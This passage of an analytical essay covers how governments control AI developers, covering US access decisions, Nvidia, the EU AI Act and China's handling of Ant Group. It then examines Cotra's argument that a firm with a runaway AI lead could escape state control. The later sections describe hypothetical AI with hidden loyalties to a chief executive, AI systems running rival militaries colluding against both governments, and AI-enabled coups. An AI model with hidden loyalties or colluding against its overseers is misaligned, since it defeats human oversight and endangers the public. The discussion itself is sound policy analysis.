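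In July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the White House was taking over decisions about who could use the most advanced models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) connects this to Gold Eagle, a new government programme for finding and repairing software flaws with private companies. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen which partners could test their most capable systems. A White House official denied the report, saying that the government did not approve releases, that testing was voluntary and that companies decided when and how widely to release a model. Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele* gives both accounts.

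The official was probably right about the law, because Trump's June order only invited developers to submit models for review. But the government had just forced a rival's models offline, so its request was hard for OpenAI to refuse. Brad Carson, the head of Public First, called the government's approach to Fable "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Carson was not neutral, because Anthropic had given his network a large sum, but officials never published a standard that anyone could use to refute him.

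Foreign competition limits how long Washington can hold models back, because customers abroad could use a Chinese model while an American one is delayed. In the week of the Gold Eagle launch, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, which it said came close to Fable and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, called this worrying and warned that the United States could lose its lead if it slowed its own companies.

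### Nvidia's chief executive leaves and returns

Federal investigators were examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud firm, had played a role in the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

The board accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November and announced it the next day. It gave no reason in its filing (The Vanguard USA, *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim*, 2026). Nvidia's shares fell more than 14 per cent early that day (Observer, *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings*, 2026). Huang then offered to come back. On 17 November the board's chair, Harvey Jones, said that Huang would not return and that the directors had accepted his resignation unanimously (RTTNews, *Nvidia Bars Huang's CEO Return*, 2026).

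Six days later the board voted to reinstate Huang, again unanimously. Trump had called for this on social media the night before (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Vice President JD Vance had spent the weekend making the president's case to the directors, an unnamed person told the Associated Press (WFTV, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Trump said that the board "decided to do what we wanted them to do". An earlier version with the same title, by Huamani and Madhani (2026), also quotes him as saying he was "represented at the board".

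The state may have overruled the board. The directors had publicly refused Huang and had no obvious new reason to want him back within a week except pressure from the White House. But Trump had a motive to exaggerate his part, and he may have given the directors an assurance that they needed and that only the government could give with much authority. According to Mint's *Jensen Huang is back at Nvidia as CEO*, Trump told CNBC that the directors had asked whether Huang's return would create a national security problem, and that the government had told them it would not.

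On the other reading, Nvidia enlisted the state. Huang wanted his job back, and employees, investors and Elon Musk supported him. The stock market had just gone through one of its worst weeks since 2008, and Trump admitted this had "probably" influenced him. On the day of the reinstatement, Nvidia's shares rose more than 31 per cent and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 4.7 per cent. Nidhi Hegde, who runs the American Economic Liberties Project, said this is what happens when one company becomes "too big to fail".

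The second reading fits better, although Huang and his supporters enlisted the president against the company's own board. Trump used no legal power, and investors plainly wanted the candidate he backed, so the episode does not show that he could have imposed one they opposed. It does support Mann's view that capitalist democracies are weak in relation to dominant groups, since a fall in one company's shares gave the president a reason to support its founder.

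Elsewhere in the government, however, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on the day Huang returned, the Justice Department continued its criminal investigation, and three House committees still planned to question him. The evidence of Nvidia's influence over these investigations is mixed. The New York Times had reported that Commerce stopped its own inquiry into Megaspeed and passed it to the Justice Department after Nvidia's representatives contacted officials, but Megaspeed still faced a criminal investigation.

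### Licence fees and public shares

A year earlier, Washington had used its power over exports to ask Nvidia for money. In August 2025 the White House announced that Nvidia would receive licences to sell its H20 chip in China and pay the government 15 per cent of the proceeds. The payment resembled an export tax, which the US Constitution forbids, and Congress had not voted for it. Nvidia still had a strong reason to agree, because it would keep 85 per cent of the proceeds and could not sell the chip in China without a licence.

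China could still block the sales. The following month, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance not to buy another Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. In Liberal.gr's *Χουάνγκ (CEO Nvidia) για την απαγόρευση από την Κίνα*, Huang says he is disappointed but that Nvidia can serve a market only if the country wants it to. A seller of advanced chips therefore needs the consent of two governments.

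Governments can also buy shares. In August 2025 the American government agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel, mostly in exchange for subsidies it already owed the company. It received no seat on the board and promised to vote with the directors on most matters, so the stake gave it little formal control. The full takeover that Schneier and Sanders propose for OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government far more control.

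Ownership can also make a government more lenient. If officials treat a few firms as national champions, and the treasury gains when those firms' shares rise, a strict safety rule costs both the government and the company money. Trump already took a strong interest in Nvidia's share price without the government owning a stake.

### Europe's untested powers

Outside China, the European Union has the most detailed legal powers over AI developers. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to document how their models work, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

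On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion. This would be painful but affordable for a firm that can raise far more from investors, though having to withdraw a model would be much more serious.

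The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under these powers by early December, but four months is too short to conclude that it won't. Under another digital law, it investigated Musk's social network, X, for two years before fining it €120 million in December 2025. Developers may also have changed their behaviour to avoid a dispute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with the act, although Meta refused.

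The American government's response to the X fine is a reason to expect European regulators to be cautious. That same month, it denied visas to Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, and to four other Europeans. A regulator who confronts a large American developer may therefore also have to deal with the American government.

### How China stopped Ant Group

China acted much faster against Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay. In October 2020 Ant was about to sell shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest share sale up to then. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Officials summoned him on 2 November and published stricter draft rules for online lending. The next day, the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale because of the changed rules, and Ant postponed the Hong Kong part.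 Trading had been due to begin two days later.

The regulators had a serious concern, because Ant arranged loans on a huge scale while banks supplied most of the money and bore most of the losses when borrowers didn't repay. The timing still suggests that Ma's speech mattered, because the authorities had let the sale proceed until then.

Over the next three years regulators reorganised the business. In April 2021 competition officials fined Alibaba, the online retailer Ma had also founded, 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion). Ant had to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. Ma gave up control in January 2023, with his share of the votes falling from more than 50 per cent to about 6 per cent. That July regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries just over 7 billion yuan. Ant then offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at about $79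 billion, a quarter of its expected value in 2020.

The state subordinated Ant rather than suppressing it, since Ant kept its customers and most of its business. Chinese founders saw what could happen to a company that challenged its regulators. The episode also hurt the state, because investors became wary of Chinese technology companies in general, and the government later tried to reassure them. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited leading entrepreneurs, including Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting in Beijing.

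### Which levers work, and who holds them

The cases involve five levers, which differ mainly in how much of a firm's business they can stop and how quickly.

| Lever | Effect so far | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | The Pentagon excluded Claude but did not remove Anthropic's limits | Any large customer |
| Export licences | Two models went offline within hours; Nvidia agreed to share revenue | States where firms develop models or make chips |
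| Courts | One blocked the widest American orders; another upheld a narrower one | States where the firm has assets or staff |
| Listing rules | China stopped Ant's sale and then reorganised the firm | States that supervise the exchange |
| Access to a market | The EU has imposed duties, but no fine is known | Large markets |

Export licences have been the US government's strongest means of control because withholding one can block a product entirely. Contracts are weaker, since a firm with enough other customers can do without the government's business. US courts can enforce an official order but can also block it, so a president's power over AI firms depends partly on judges. China's leaders faced no comparable check when they acted against Ant.

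States can also use their power over stock listings for different purposes. American securities regulators mostly judge whether a company has told investors the truth, and they let Anthropic go public while the Pentagon still called it a security risk. Listing rules gave outsiders information about Anthropic's contracts, but the administration had no obvious way to use them to stop the share sale. In China, the decision to list depended much more on official approval.

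Host states, where firms have their headquarters, staff and main assets, have more power over them than foreign governments do because they can act on the firms directly. The Commerce Department's letter in June cut off Fable's users in every country, and no foreign government had a say. A foreign regulator can usually remove a model only from its own market, and the ban also hurts any local companies that depend on the model. A host state can hold executives personally responsible, and it can support its firms against other governments, as Washington did with visas.

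Hosting a key supplier gives a state some of the same power. Dutch officials license exports of machines from ASML, the only maker of equipment for printing the most advanced chips, and most of TSMC's best factories are in Taiwan. But the Netherlands introduced its controls under heavy American pressure, and Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons. Both governments can use these suppliers as bargaining power, although neither can easily do so against Washington.

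## Could an AI firm grow beyond any state's control?

The means states have used to control AI firms depend on conditions that may not last. In 2026, a government in a dispute with one developer could turn to another, and no developer could have kept the police out of its offices. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that a company with a large enough lead might escape both limits. If she is right, an AI firm could gain armed force, the lack of which most clearly separates it from the East India Company.

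### Cotra's premises

She starts from the idea that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, much as the police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. AI systems can already find a huge range of weaknesses in important software, so developers have to use AI to find and repair them in time. She thinks the same could happen with financial fraud, propaganda and armed drones, and that every country's armed forces would eventually depend wholly on AI.

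This dependence would not give any single company much power if buyers could choose among several equally good systems. Cotra accepts that they can now, describing ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable and putting Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another. But she expects AI to speed up AI research enormously, and a few months would then be enough for the leader to move much further ahead.

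She thinks the point to watch is "AI research parity", when a company's research would slow more if it lost its AI systems than if it lost all its human researchers. She sees a good chance that a company a few months ahead at around that time would soon have AI vastly more powerful than anyone else's. Other firms' systems might then be useless against it, so people would have to rely on the leader's own AI to protect themselves from it.

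The company could use this position in two ways. If it sold its AI to the government, the police and the armed forces would rely on one supplier. If that AI secretly obeyed the company's chief executive, it would be like filling the government with foreign double agents. The company could instead keep its best AI for itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. Cotra calls this second possibility plausible and says it depends on how fast AI improves.

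She also worries that AI systems might pursue goals that nobody intended. In one scenario she cites, the systems running the American and Chinese armed forces cooperate against both governments. But her argument about companies holds even if AI does exactly what its owner wants.

### How a four-month lead could grow

Suppose two firms' best models each gain 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. This is close to the recent pace of the best models. One firm leads by four months, or 5 points. If the leader's pace triples to 45 points a year and its rival's stays the same, the gap after a year is 5 + 45 − 15 = 35 points.

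The result depends heavily on what the rival does. The last column below shows how long the rival would take to gain as many points as the gap if it kept up its end-of-year pace.

| Which firm speeds up | Gap after a year | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 points | 4 months |
| Both, on the same day | 5 points | About 6 weeks |
| The leader first, then the rival when it reaches the same level | 15 points | 4 months |
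| Only the leader | 35 points | 2 years and 4 months |

The third case is closest to Cotra's reasoning. The rival is still four months behind, but that lag now amounts to three times as many points. The fourth case also requires that the rival not speed up at all, perhaps because it cannot copy the leader's methods or buy enough chips.

The tripling is an assumption, not a forecast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an August 2025 survey about a similar acceleration, which asked whether growth in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) gave it 8 per cent.

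The index does not measure power either. A gap of 35 points is about twice the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and its later model Claude Opus 4.8. That would be a very large difference in ability at software and research, but nobody knows whether any lead on the index would let a company defeat an army, or how large that lead would have to be.

### Labour that cannot walk out

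Earlier networks needed many people, and those people could refuse to cooperate. Rinaldo degli Albizzi lost control of Florence after too few of his supporters answered his summons. The tsar fell when his soldiers joined the crowds in Petrograd, and the East India Company lost India after its sepoys rebelled. In 2023 OpenAI's employees helped bring back their chief executive by threatening to leave.

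AI labour might remove this limit. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who try to seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and that AI could do their work instead. They are particularly concerned about AI that is loyal to a leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to the most capable systems. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process. They argue that states and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, people lose bargaining power, even if nobody intends it.

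Both arguments apply to governments as well as firms. A president with an automated army would have less to fear from a mutiny, and could use that army against an AI company. The firm gains more than the state only if it keeps control of the systems after selling them, which is why Cotra worries about secret loyalties. Software can refuse orders too, as Claude did when some government users made requests its restrictions ruled out, but the developer largely decides which ones it refuses.

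AI labour is already plentiful at some developers. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic imagines firms of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Cotra and Piper had suggested earlier, in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, that a laboratory could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold once AI could fully replace its employees.

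However, these agents work on computers, and people still build, repair and guard data centres. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra says AI will more likely than not be able to sustain itself without people within ten years. She thinks weaker milestones may matter more for policy, such as how many people a population of AI systems needs and whether those people must be experts or could just follow the AI's instructions. A firm that needed a few thousand technicians would still have to keep them willing to work, though it would be easier to pay or watch them than an army of 200,000.

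### What the developers report

The companies' own figures are the best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February 2026. The index behind this figure borrows a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI automates each one. The scale runs from level 0, where people work without AI, to level 5, where no people are involved. "Leads" is level 4, where AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that more than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, but none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

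Anthropic made this estimate from internal records such as staff messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that developers have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work could distort the result. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast the research advances.

Measures of speed are less certain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

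Tests with a fixed goal produced more striking results. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Another test was on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best expected results. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and how to score it.

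OpenAI reported similar progress in *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post. It said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the system and set the company's priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

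According to another OpenAI figure from July 2026, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, the share of the company's research compute used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it cannot exceed 100 per cent, but we cannot work out its current size from the increase alone.

These reports support Cotra's premise that AI can speed up AI research, though by an uncertain amount. They provide weaker evidence that one firm could pull ahead of the others, because the two companies are reporting similar changes at about the same time.

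### Is the feedback self-sustaining?

AI could speed up research for a while without setting off an acceleration that keeps itself going. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI is enough to make progress faster and faster with no increase in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. They multiply three quantities to test for this, and the product must be greater than 1:

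return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability

They estimate the return to research by comparing how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. They estimate the effect of better algorithms from past data on compute and capability, which suggest a value of about 6.5. One more index point then requires about 15 per cent better algorithms (1 divided by 6.5), and therefore about 15 per cent more research effort. The process sustains itself only if each new point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

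Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain in researchers' productivity at about 9 per cent a point. They base this on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and the 16-point difference in score between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. At 15 per cent a point, researchers would have become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining but that the gain per point has been rising.

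The result depends heavily on the calculation's assumptions. Their paper also lists a 2026 estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold. Using that figure and changing nothing else would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent. But research effort has probably grown faster since companies began using coding agents heavily, which would raise the threshold again. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that feedback could overcome the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find. The newer paper's results don't rule this out, but they make it hard to claim that it is already happening.

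Progress could also come in spurts. If AI speeds up one part of model training and people remain slow at another, the slow part soon limits overall progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an early case, in which Claude wrote code faster than Anthropic's staff could review it. Faster progress might also stay limited to areas such as programming and mathematics, because AI learns fastest at tasks with answers that are easy to check. A narrow lead could still be dangerous in hacking, but building a new weapon would also require materials, factories and tests.

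Cotra's argument does not require the acceleration to be fully self-sustaining. A leading company with rising revenue can buy more chips as well as improve its algorithms, and even a temporary spurt could widen its lead. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could become large differences in power. They most doubt how fast and broad the change will be, and her argument is most vulnerable on those same points.

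### Police, power stations and rivals

A data centre stays where it is built, so the government of that country can send in the police or cut off its electricity. In June 2026, a letter from Washington was enough to take two of Anthropic's models offline. Even local opposition can stop construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that companies cancelled for this reason in the first three months of 2026.

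Cotra does not discuss police or power supplies, but her two scenarios suggest two replies. Officials might not dare to switch off a system that ran their defences, and a company with new weapons might be able to stop them. Both assume that the state fails to act until it is too late. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is some evidence against this, since the department says it stopped using Claude for war within months. It could do so partly because other companies sold comparable models, and Cotra expects that to change.

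The objection about territory also applies to some countries much more than others. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that if AI can improve itself but still needs huge amounts of energy, computing power and money, countries behind the United States and China may never catch up. A firm could then be beyond most governments' control even if the United States or China could still shut it down.

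AI firms also depend on others for chips and electricity, so a supplier could slow a firm that was pulling far ahead. Eth and Davidson's argument suggests that better software limits this leverage, because it can get more out of chips a company already has. It is unclear how much more, since new algorithms need testing, which also uses chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. If the number of AI researchers grows but the supply of chips does not, many of them may have to wait to run experiments. Studies of how far extra researchers can make up for scarce chips have been inconclusive.

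Rivals also limit a firm's power. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the best models overall. A government that has downloaded such a model does not have to worry that its developer will cut off access. Cotra responds that three months could become a very long time if research accelerates. Comparisons of released models may also understate the leader's advantage, because a company can use its best model privately for months. OpenAI has already built a model that it decided not to release, though for safety reasons.

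### If governments move first

Some of Cotra's readers think states would act before a company became so powerful. One, who comments as Linch, thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely, with the president's administration controlling which models companies release and what goals they train them to follow. This would be subordination in the terms used here. Linch found that worrying too, because it would concentrate power in the government instead.

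Recent events support this objection more than they support Cotra. American officials had ignored or promoted AI developers for years, but they restricted Anthropic's models within days of a warning about the models' hacking abilities. Still, they were reacting to a model that the public was already using, and they would have had much less warning of one that a company kept to itself.

Cotra's remedies are meant to prevent this kind of secrecy. She would require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that no company could keep a private advantage. That requirement conflicts with the limits the government put on Anthropic's models in June. A government could perhaps make an exception for dangerous abilities, but those would matter most in a struggle for power.

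She would also require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have controls that stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. Such a model could refuse an illegal order, as a soldier might. The requirement would not settle disputes over what the law should allow, such as Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon over "all lawful uses". It would help restrain a government only if that government could not rewrite the law.

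Cotra considered a third remedy, keeping several companies at the same level, but thought it would be hard to arrange. A close race also leaves each company less time to make its AI safe.

Her two preferred rules would need outsiders to check that companies obeyed them. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to admit outside evaluators, who will monitor its figures on automated research and have access comparable to its own risk-assessment teams'. This could give the public earlier warning of a growing lead, but Anthropic volunteered for it, and no American law requires its rivals to do the same.
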